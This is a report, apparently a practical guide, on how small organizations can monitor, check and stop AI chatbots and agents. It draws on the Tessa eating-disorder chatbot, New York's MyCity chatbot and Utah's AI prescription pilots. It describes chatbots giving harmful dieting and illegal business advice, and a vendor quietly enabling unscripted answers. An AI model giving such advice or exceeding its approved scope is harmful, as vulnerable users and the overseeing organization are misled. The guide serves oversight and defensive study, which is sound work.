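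Keeping transcripts is also risky. Keith Porcaro, who taught the Duke class, warns that people disclose sensitive information to these chatbots and that organizations need to protect it from government subpoenas. A transcript could reveal that a visitor has no legal status. The group could read its sample every week, then delete the transcripts and keep only the wrong answers, with identifying details removed.

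The group also shouldn't rely on the chatbot to send people to a human. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. If a phone number is always shown beside the chat window, users would see it whatever the chatbot writes.

### The eating disorder chatbot Tessa

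The best-documented failure of a nonprofit's public chatbot happened at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US advocacy group. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and other universities built the chatbot, Tessa, with NEDA funding. Tessa was designed to prevent eating disorders by leading women at risk through eight conversations on subjects such as body image and healthy eating. It was not meant for people who already had a disorder. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, operated the software.

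Tessa originally used only prewritten answers. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, a 2023 paper, disputes that Tessa was truly rule-based, on the grounds that the algorithm that judged the tone of users' messages was AI. However, that algorithm helped choose between scripts and did not write new ones.

Prewritten answers could still do harm. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who told the chatbot, Tessa, that she felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa praised her for recognizing a moment of confidence. The researchers found such replies by reading transcripts every month, and changed many of the scripts to more neutral wording. Seven reviewers, a mix of mental health professionals and psychology students, read over 150,000 lines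 in at most 60 hours over six months. That is under two seconds a line, which may be enough time to notice a cruel reply but is much too little to check a fact such as a visa deadline.

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, after a clinical trial with promising results. NEDA did not pay Cass for the service, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

Later that year, Cass added generative AI, so Tessa could write answers that nobody had approved. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change as part of a "systems upgrade". NEDA thought the original closed system was still running. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

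NEDA knew about some bad answers. In October 2022, it forwarded screenshots from Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorder nonprofit, showing Tessa telling her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from a script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research team, said her team hadn't written it. Rauws also said NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen an unscripted answer months before the scandal, perhaps without realizing it was unscripted.

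On March 31, 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its human helpline and "pivot" to Tessa. She later denied that Tessa was a replacement. In late May, news of the closure prompted Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, to try the chatbot. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and weighing herself daily.

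Maxwell posted about the conversation on Instagram and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA said it learned of the problem on the night of Monday, May 29, according to Fortune (2023), and it took Tessa down on May 30. Maxwell said in an interview transcribed by Connecticut Public (2023) that this happened within hours of her sending the screenshots.

Cass later found about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over the holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. A low number of complaints would be weak evidence of safety anyway, because someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight.

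No equivalent service replaced Tessa. NEDA still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of resources, and said it was developing new programs. Tessa was to stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. The helpline, where people had waited up to seven days for a reply, closed even though Tessa was offline.

### What NEDA could have caught without technical staff

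Even without an engineer, NEDA could have seen the danger in a chatbot that generates its own advice about food. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had used prewritten answers because AI wasn't ready for NEDA's users. If Cass had clearly notified NEDA of the change, NEDA could have refused it or had the researchers test it.

The notice would have needed to be in plain language. Rauws called the new function an "enhanced question and answer feature", which sounds harmless to people who don't work with software. A technical employee would probably have asked what it meant. An organization without technical staff can ask its vendor the same question at every update, "Can the chatbot now give answers that nobody wrote in advance?"

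Even without a notice, NEDA's staff might have discovered the change by asking Tessa a few test questions about dieting each month. Maxwell began with an ordinary question, and a psychologist who tried Tessa afterwards got the same weight-loss target. Tessa wasn't meant for people with eating disorders, but anyone could open the website, so staff would have had to ask their questions as someone with an eating disorder.

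Checking transcripts would probably have worked too. If one message in 1,000 was harmful, someone would have to read about 3,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That would take an hour and a half at most at the original reviewers' pace, and a search for "calories" would take a minute. But the rate may well have been lower before the holiday weekend, because many people were deliberately asking about weight that weekend.

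Technical staff could have tested each new version automatically, blocked certain topics and used the logs to find when the bad answers began. But they might not have recognized the advice as harmful, because seeing that it was dangerous on this website took knowledge of eating disorders. Rauws said that Cass had restricted Tessa to authoritative sources, and advice to lose one to two pounds a week is reasonable for many people who need to lose weight.

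NEDA's managers decided to close the helpline while the alternatives to it were limited. An engineer could not have prevented this, but the closure left NEDA with less to offer when it had to stop Tessa.

### A slower stop in New York, and a vendor feature in 2026

New York City surely has far more technical staff than NEDA, but it took much longer to stop a faulty chatbot. The city launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. In 2024, reporters found that the chatbot was giving answers that would lead businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

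The city kept the chatbot running. It improved some answers and told users to "always double-check" the information and not to treat it as legal advice, THE CITY (2024) reported that April. This left the checking to business owners who used the chatbot because they did not know the rules. The city took the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, about 22 months later, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings.

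Expertise had little to do with why NEDA stopped its chatbot in one day and New York took 22 months. NEDA considered a few screenshots reason enough to stop, while New York's previous mayor, Eric Adams, defended the city's chatbot and said the city would fix it over time.

A vendor's feature also surprised an organization in a more recent case, though it involved adverts and not a chatbot. In October 2026, AI-generated adverts inviting people to join the National Trust, a British heritage charity, appeared on TikTok. The charity said an automated feature of TikTok's advertising service had produced them in error, according to Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026). It paused all its TikTok adverts while it investigated. A marketing consultant pointed out that advertisers could turn the feature off in their settings. Again, outsiders noticed the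 content because it looked wrong for the organization, and stopping it took no technical skill.

### Clients as the only checkers

Members of the public have trouble judging a chatbot's answers even when they have time to think. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of fictional medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

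When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and worse at naming conditions.

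Accuracy in identifying conditions fell in two steps. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. They chose only slightly better than chance, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models mentioned.

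The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are surely out of date. A better chatbot may ask about missing symptoms and make fewer wrong suggestions, but a client may find its wrong answers just as hard to recognize.

The trial also gives the advocacy group a reason to test its chatbot with real people. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. A vendor that tests only on simulated clients could easily overestimate how well its chatbot works. Testing with five or six of the group's clients, who would ask about their situations in their own words, might reveal problems that the simulation missed.

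Client satisfaction is a poor substitute for this kind of testing. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated several chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, but the lay people rated them all about equally. With one chatbot, lay people found answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that the group shouldn't treat thumbs-up ratings as a measure of accuracy.

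Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of organizations' public chatbots in real use. Related experiments suggest that people rely less on wrong answers when the chatbot cites sources, probably because the answers are easier to check. Explanations without sources can make people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The advocacy group should therefore have its chatbot link each answer to an official page or a page its lawyers wrote. The link will help less if the visitor came to the chatbot because the official page is only in English.

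Clients can still report mistakes they notice. A visitor may go to the address the chatbot gave her and find that the office has moved, or a lawyer may tell her that the chatbot got her deadline wrong. A "report a wrong answer" button that reaches a staff member costs little, but the first client to report a mistake may already have been harmed by it.

### A stopping procedure for the advocacy group

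The EU AI Act's duties to suspend a tool and report faults almost certainly don't apply to this chatbot, so the group has to set its own rules. The procedure below fits on one page and takes no technical expertise to follow.

Any employee, or any volunteer who answers the phone, may switch the chatbot off without asking first. Waiting for permission could lead a visitor to lose her case, while an unnecessary shutdown only slows answers for an evening. Only the director may turn the chatbot back on, after consulting someone who knows immigration law.

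At least two people should know how to turn off the chatbot and should practice doing so twice a year. Whoever edits the website should be able to remove the chat window even when the vendor's support line is closed. If visitors can also reach the chatbot by text message or social media, the organization has to turn it off there too.

The group should decide in advance when to stop the chatbot, so that a volunteer doesn't have to argue about it on a Saturday night.

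| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| One credible report of a wrong deadline, hearing date or court address | Switch off, then investigate |
| Advice to skip a hearing, sign a form or leave the country | Switch off, then investigate |
| Answers on topics the group has not allowed | Switch off and rerun the test questions |
| An update that lets the chatbot write its own answers, without notice | Switch off and rerun the test questions |
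| Several smaller errors on one topic in a week | Block the topic, or switch off if that isn't possible |
| Clumsy wording or a broken link | Leave on and tell the vendor |

A screenshot is enough to make a report of a wrong answer credible. Staff can ask the chatbot the same question, but a correct answer the second time doesn't prove that the report was false. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

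Under these rules, a group could have to switch its chatbot off very often. At the Nevada rate of 1%, a group with 300 conversations a week would have about three harmful ones. If the same topic causes a second stop within a few months, the group should permanently remove that topic from the chatbot. If stops continue across many topics, the group should consider whether visitors would be better off with a page of answers written by a lawyer. It should also consider what people do when the chatbot is off, since some will probably ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no information about the group's services.

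The group should prepare a web page in advance to replace the chatbot if it has to be stopped. The page should be in visitors' main languages and include a phone number, opening hours, a form for requesting a call and a lawyer's answers to the 20 most common questions. Staff can't take over all the chatbot's work, because 300 conversations a week at ten minutes a call would take 50 hours. People with a hearing or deadline in the next two weeks should therefore get the first calls, and the page should tell everyone else how long they may have to wait.

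Staff should save the faulty conversation before any automatic deletion, remove names, and send it to the vendor with the correct answer. They should also try to reach visitors who may have received the same wrong answer, but most will be anonymous, so the group needs to post a notice on its website and social media. "Our chatbot gave some people the wrong deadline for this form, and the correct deadline is 30 days" is much more useful than an apology for "inaccurate information". On the same day, staff should tell churches, shelters and other organizations that send people to the chatbot, because they may know who used it.

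Before the organization restarts the chatbot, the vendor should explain what went wrong and what it changed. Someone who knows immigration law should then ask the chatbot the usual test questions and the one it failed, each several times in different words, and check the answers. For the first week after the restart, staff should read every conversation about the topic that caused the stop.

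## Vendor-side defaults that could replace in-house expertise

If a clinic or charity cannot build its own protections, the vendor might build them into the tool. A vendor-side default is a protective setting or service that works unless the organization turns it off, such as a chat window that always shows a phone number. Defaults appeal to small organizations because nobody on staff has to design them. But each default covers only part of oversight, and some fail in ways a busy nurse or caseworker would not notice.

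### Locking the tool to tested uses

A locked tool does only what its vendor has tested it to do, so staff no longer have to work out which uses are safe. In the EU, a lock that blocked CV sorting could also keep the housing charity from accidentally becoming the provider of a high-risk system, which could otherwise happen if someone typed a few instructions into its office chatbot.

Utah has several recent examples. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a state-authorized pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI uses facial images and structured clinical data to select from preapproved treatment pathways, and that it does not offer oral drugs or treat severe acne. Patients whose treatment isn't working go to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's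 *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Another company, Doctronic, has an AI that renews existing prescriptions in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic limited it to 191 common drugs and left out all injectables. A third program, Legion, covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

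A lock limits how bad the worst output can be. An AI that can choose only among acne creams cannot prescribe an opioid, but it can still choose the wrong cream, and the lock has no effect on how often that happens. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but this is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure whether patients' skin improved.

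Locked settings also fail if the vendor changes them, as Cass did when it added generative AI to Tessa. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) guards against this by forbidding Nolla from using its legal waiver for any service outside the approved proposal and requiring all parties to sign any change to that proposal. The housing charity's subscription probably has no such clause.

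Even settings that the vendor has firmly locked may not suit the organization. A triage tool that the vendor tested only on English messages is no safer for a patient who writes in Portuguese, unless the locked settings also cover language. Staff may also turn to other tools. If the charity's approved tool won't summarize a landlord's letter, a caseworker in a hurry may paste it into a free chatbot instead.

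### Declining to answer when unsure

A tool that declines to answer passes the case to a person instead of guessing. Deciding which outputs deserve a closer look is a difficult part of checking, and the tool takes it over from staff.

Suppose the clinic's triage tool labels 1,000 messages a month, 50 of them wrongly. The vendor then changes it to leave the 100 messages with the lowest confidence scores unlabeled, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The nurse now reads those 100 messages without a label, and the other 900 contain only 20 errors. But if the confidence scores were unrelated to the errors, the 100 messages would include only about five of them, and the nurse would gain very little from the extra reading.

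Language models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates how often a model guessed instead of declining on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November figure comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

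| Model | Date (2026) | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

If the advocacy group's chatbot handles 300 conversations a week and lacks the answer in 15 of them, about nine visitors a week would get a wrong answer at a 59% guessing rate. At a 4% rate, one visitor would get a wrong answer about every 12 days.

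However, the guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. A model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives five or six, but it leaves 44 people without an answer instead of four. At 300 conversations a week, over 130 people would be looking for a human to talk to. The group would also have to test the chatbot on its own questions, because a model may guess more or less often when answering from approved documents than on general facts.

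In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI declined to approve 28% of renewal requests and referred them to Doctronic's physicians for review. The physicians called 31% of these referrals "overly cautious", or about nine in every 100 requests. They also did not initially agree with 9% of the AI's approvals, or six or seven in every 100 requests. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small, and Utah has started an independent review.

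Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could be right for patients who would otherwise go without their medicine. But unless the AI also gets better at recognizing which requests a physician ought to see, the change will let some of those through. A customer would notice the shorter queue but probably not the extra mistakes.

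### Asking for the user's judgment before showing the AI's

Some tools hide their suggestion until the user has made a decision. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think instead of automatically accepting a suggestion. It helps users check the tool's suggestions, but they still have to do the checking themselves.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which predates today's chatbots. One version of their tool made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

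Other experiments have had mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two of them. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people and an algorithm did better together when the people decided first. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that deciding first made people less likely to agree with an AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

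*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a larger study, in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three kinds of forced pause did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy thinking hard about problems. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such people are also more likely to rely too much on AI. A default pause may therefore be least useful to the staff most prone to overreliance.

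Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion can also make people stubborn. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Each participant chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%, no better than if they had accepted every AI suggestion. They gave up a correct first answer 34% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and changed a wrong one only 48% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. All 283 participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the analysis does not show how they would have done if they had seen it first.

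Forcing functions also take up staff time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stricter forcing improves decisions but makes a tool less pleasant to use. If the clinic's nurse had to sort every message before seeing the label, the clinic would have little need for the triage tool, and it would have no reason to buy a note-taker that made the doctor write the note first.

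A sensible compromise is to hide the label on a random sample of messages, perhaps one in 20. The nurse would sort 50 of the 1,000 monthly messages unaided. This would keep the nurse in practice and also provide a monthly check of the tool's accuracy that nobody has to remember to run. After three months the clinic would have 150 cases, enough to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. Nobody seems to have tested whether a pause on some messages makes people more careful with the others.

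### Explanations and confidence scores

A tool can show users an explanation of why it gave an output, or a confidence score for how likely the output is to be right. Both are supposed to make checking easier. Vendors like them because they don't slow anyone down, but the evidence for them is weaker than for forced pauses.

Spillner and colleagues gave some participants an explanation with each suggestion. It listed which facts about the student had mattered most, as colored highlights, a bar chart or written text. All three formats contained the same information, but written text was the most persuasive. It multiplied the odds that someone would switch to the AI's answer by 6.5, compared with no explanation.

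Text explanations misled people without AI experience more than any other format did. These people switched to the AI's answer 73.3% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right, and 76.7% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, so the explanations gave them almost no help in telling good advice from bad. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%.

Staff at a small organization are more likely to resemble the first group, so this result matters a great deal for them. The result is limited, though, because participants reported their own experience with AI, and the split between right and wrong suggestions is descriptive, with no statistical test. Experience also did not protect people from every format, since bar charts misled experienced participants 59% of the time.

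Most participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to pick the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that task, and participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. Still, a caseworker who skims an explanation because it confirms what they already think would miss an error they share with the tool.

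Explanations help if they make an output quick to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. It also cites an experiment in which seeing part of the AI's solution helped people reject wrong answers, but seeing the complete solution helped them more.

This suggests that a small organization should look for tools that link their outputs to the source material. If note-taking software links each drug dose to the moment in the recording when the doctor said it, the doctor can check the dose in a few seconds. A paragraph justifying the dose gives the doctor more to read and nothing to check it against. For the housing charity, a score with links to the sentences in the application that raised it would be better than a fluent summary of the family's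 needs. However, links show only what the tool used, so if it overlooked the eviction date, nothing on the screen will direct staff to it.

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that reliable scores are still difficult to calculate for language models, which tend to write confidently whether or not they are right. A score that is calibrated across all of a vendor's customers can also be wrong for one group of applicants.

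A caseworker can roughly check the tool's confidence scores by counting the errors in 20 outputs marked "90% sure". If the scores are accurate, about two should be wrong, and five or more will be wrong only about 4% of the time. Finding five or more errors is therefore a good reason to stop relying on the scores and call the vendor.

### Automatic logs and performance alerts

Logs and alerts automate the clerical part of monitoring. The software records every output and override, compares this month's figures with earlier ones, and sends a message if something has changed. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* reports that Doctronic's system logs all decisions so that health systems and regulators can review them later.

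A vendor can also see patterns that no single customer could. If 200 clinics use the same triage tool and each rereads 20 messages a month, the vendor gets 4,000 checked labels a month. One clinic would need more than 16 years to collect that many. A single clinic would take years to notice an update that raised the error rate from 5% to 7%, but the vendor could detect it in about a week.

The vendor has this advantage only if somebody checks the tool's labels. A log records that the tool marked a message as routine, but not that the patient had a heart attack that evening. Without outcomes or a reviewer's judgment, the vendor can tell from an alert that the tool is behaving differently, but can't tell whether it is making more mistakes.

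Pooled figures also hide local faults. If the tool's error rate is 15% at one clinic and 5% at the other 199, the average is 5.05%, which won't trigger an alert set on the average. To find the fault, the vendor would have to examine each clinic separately, and would then have only as many cases to work with as that clinic does.

Too many alerts are also a problem. If the software tests ten figures every month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the clinic has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each month. Staff will soon start deleting the alert emails. A better default would send alerts first to the vendor's engineers, who could rule out the obvious false alarms and tell the clinic in plain language what has changed and what to do about it.

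There is little evidence on how well any of this works for small organizations.

### A second model that checks the first

A vendor can have a second AI model check the first one's output before a person sees it. The second model might compare a draft note with the transcript, or label each message independently and send the nurse any message the two models label differently. This takes over much of the routine checking, and a run of 200 correct labels does not make the model's checks less thorough, as it can with a human reviewer.

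This default misses messages that both models mislabel. Suppose each model mislabels 5% of the clinic's messages. Because there are only two labels, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and the nurse reads only those messages.

| Out of 1,000 messages | Errors are unrelated | Half of each model's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong, and nobody notices | 2 or 3 | 25 |
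| The models disagree, and the nurse reads the message | 95 | 50 |

When both models make the same errors, about ten times as many get through. The nurse also has only half as many messages to read, so the worse system is more convenient and looks more accurate. The clinic could not tell from the number of disagreements alone whether both models are good or both are wrong about the same messages.

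Models share errors for several reasons. The vendor may run the same model twice with different instructions, or use two models that learned from much the same text. The input may also be wrong. If the speech recognition software transcribes "Celexa", an antidepressant, as "Celebrex", a painkiller, a checker that compares the note with the transcript will find that they match. It would have to check the recording to find the mistake.

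Ibrahim and colleagues used this kind of check in their research. They had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents as involving overreliance or not, and counted only those on which all three agreed. One of the researchers then validated the results by hand, a sensible precaution because two of the three models came from the same company.

A small organization should ask whether the second model, which checks the first one's output, comes from a different developer and works from the original recording or document. It should also ask how many known errors the checker caught in testing, because the rate at which it agrees with the first model is almost meaningless on its own.

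### Agents that act by themselves

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments, instead of only giving advice. Checking an agent's output after it has acted may be too late, so defaults for agents mostly take over the job of stopping them. For example, suppose the housing charity has an agent that books hotel rooms for families with nowhere to sleep that night.

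Spending limits cap how much money an AI agent can lose. If a charity limits its booking agent to €150 per booking and €600 a day, and somebody checks the bookings every Monday, the agent can waste at most €4,200 before a person notices. The daily limit is necessary because the agent could make many small bookings. Staff who know the budget can set both limits without technical expertise. But spending limits don't prevent harms that involve no spending, such as an email that gives a woman's new address to her violent partner.

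Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. The agent could book only rooms with free cancellation, archive files instead of deleting them, and save emails as drafts. This works if somebody checks the action while it can still be undone. If the agent sends a family to the wrong town at 10 p.m., staff who arrive in the morning will be too late to spare them a bad night.

For anything else, the agent can ask a person for approval first. This seems the safest default, but it is also the easiest to undermine. If the agent asks 60 times a day and nearly every request is fine, people stop reading and click "approve". Spending two minutes on each request would take two hours a day, and no caseworker has that much time.

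Direct evidence on approval requests is scarce, but related studies support this worry. Spillner's participants barely read explanations for suggestions they already agreed with, and most approval requests are for something the person expected. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about settling borderline cases and looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak.

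An agent should therefore ask for approval rarely and only with good reason. The charity might require approval only for a new hotel, a booking over the limit or a message that contains an address. If that leaves five requests a day, a caseworker can spend two minutes on each. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which added friction and selective delegation changed how much people relied on agents, but this does not show that a particular set of approval rules will work in a charity.

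The vendor could also occasionally insert a fake request that the caseworker should refuse, such as a booking for a family that already has a home. If the caseworker approves it, the software cancels the action and shows what was wrong. This would make the clinic's yearly seeded-error exercise continuous and let the director see whether anyone is still reading the requests.

### Utah's schedule for acne prescriptions

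Approval requests do not have to continue at the same rate forever. The Utah acne pilot has a schedule that starts with approval of every prescription and ends with occasional spot checks. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's details:

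- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a clinician.

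Accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. The company's post describes reviews at least weekly in the middle stage and a monthly sample at the end, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no errors, the rule of three gives the highest error rate each stage could miss, at 95% confidence.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Error rate could still be as high as |
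|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% |
| Review of every case afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| 10% sample, with 200 prescriptions a month | 20 a month | 15% |
| 10% sample, with 1,000 prescriptions a month | 100 a month | 3% |

If the 500 patients in the middle stage include the first 100, that stage covers only 400 new patients and the limit is 0.75%. If a single physician catches only half the errors, the 0.6% limit becomes 1.2%. If two physicians in the first stage each independently catch half the errors, together they catch three quarters, and the limit is 4% instead of 6%.

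Patients are best protected during the first 100 cases, when a physician can stop a bad prescription before it does any harm, but 100 cases are too few to reveal a rare problem. The next 500 provide much more evidence, but a patient may have used an unsuitable cream for days before a physician reviews the case.

The final stage is the weakest measure of the AI's current performance. With 200 prescriptions a month and a 10% error rate, a monthly sample of 20 would contain no errors about 12% of the time. Combining samples from several months gives more certainty, but only if the AI has stayed the same. Weekly sampling reveals a serious fault earlier, but it does not improve the evidence if the total number of cases is the same.

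#### The targets for moving on

Physicians will find some errors, or at least some prescriptions they would not have written. Nolla says it can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement from physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

Chance will considerably affect whether the AI meets the target of 95% agreement with physicians. If physicians would disagree with it 8% of the time in the long run, it still has an 18% chance of meeting the target over 100 patients. If they would disagree only 4% of the time, roughly what Nolla's own figure implies, it has a 21% chance of missing the target. Over 500 patients, the chance of wrongly meeting the target falls to under 1% and the chance of wrongly missing it to about 10%, so the decision after the middle stage should be much more reliable.

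The result also depends on how the company counts disagreements. In Doctronic's pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's approvals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. Under a 95% target, the AI would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if agreement from either physician was enough. A schedule should therefore specify in advance whose opinion settles a disagreement.

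Requiring no serious adverse events is strict, but it can miss rare harm. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among 500 patients. That risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, and the company chose acne partly because treating it is low-risk. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can cause heart problems. Doctronic's schedule is longer, with physicians reviewing its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

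#### The same schedule for a triage tool

A vendor could build a similar schedule into the clinic's triage tool. If the clinic receives 1,000 messages a month, the nurse would read the first 100, about three days' worth, before the labels took effect. The nurse would then read the next 500 on the day they arrived, which would take about two weeks, and a sample of 100 a month after that. At a minute per message, the monthly sample would take under two hours.

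This would give the clinic a local evaluation, which few small organizations have. The software would choose the sample and keep count, so the nurse would need only domain knowledge. The schedule should start again after a major update.

However, the first 600 messages would include only about 18 urgent ones, too few to show how many emergencies the tool misses. The clinic also has no state office to decide whether the tool may move to the next stage, so one of the doctors would have to decide. The vendor should not be able to skip a stage without asking that doctor.

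### How far defaults can go

The best argument for relying on defaults is that the vendor has engineers who know the tool, records from hundreds of customers and the power to fix a fault for all of them at once. A default also keeps working when a clinic's only nurse leaves. Utah's agreement with Nolla takes this approach. It requires the company to have the technical expertise to run the AI responsibly, makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring the AI, and does not require patients to check anything.

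That arrangement suits acne creams because the company employs the physicians, collects the photographs and follows up with patients every week. The housing charity's vendor does none of this. No default it sets can correct for facts it doesn't have, such as what the landlord's letter said when it arrived after the tool had scored the application, or where a rejected family slept.

Vendors may not know their own products well either, because many build on a general-purpose model from another company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams and found that such vendors can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Their customers then have even less information. A vendor's promise to detect drift is worth less if the company that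 makes the underlying model can change it without telling the vendor.

Vendors also gain from interrupting users less. Pauses, refusals and approval requests annoy some users, and customers are more likely to complain about a tool that declines too often than about errors they don't notice. In the experiments, forced pauses reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the pauses. A vendor that tries to please its customers will tend to drop the pauses and keep the fluent explanations, even though these mislead inexperienced users.

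Vendors have reasons to be careful. They can lose customers over a scandal like Tessa's, and Utah does not let Nolla disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI's outputs cause. But these incentives are much weaker when harm is hard to see or trace, as when a family is ranked 40 places too low and never finds out. Laws and contracts can require vendors to supply defaults, but somebody still has to check whether the defaults work.

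A small organization can do some of this without technical expertise:

| Default | A test that staff can do |
|---|---|
| Locked uses | Ask the immigration chatbot for advice on a divorce |
| Declining when unsure | Ask 20 questions about forms and offices that don't exist |
| Judgment first | See whether the label is really hidden, or one click away |
| Explanations | Time how long it takes to verify ten outputs with and without them |
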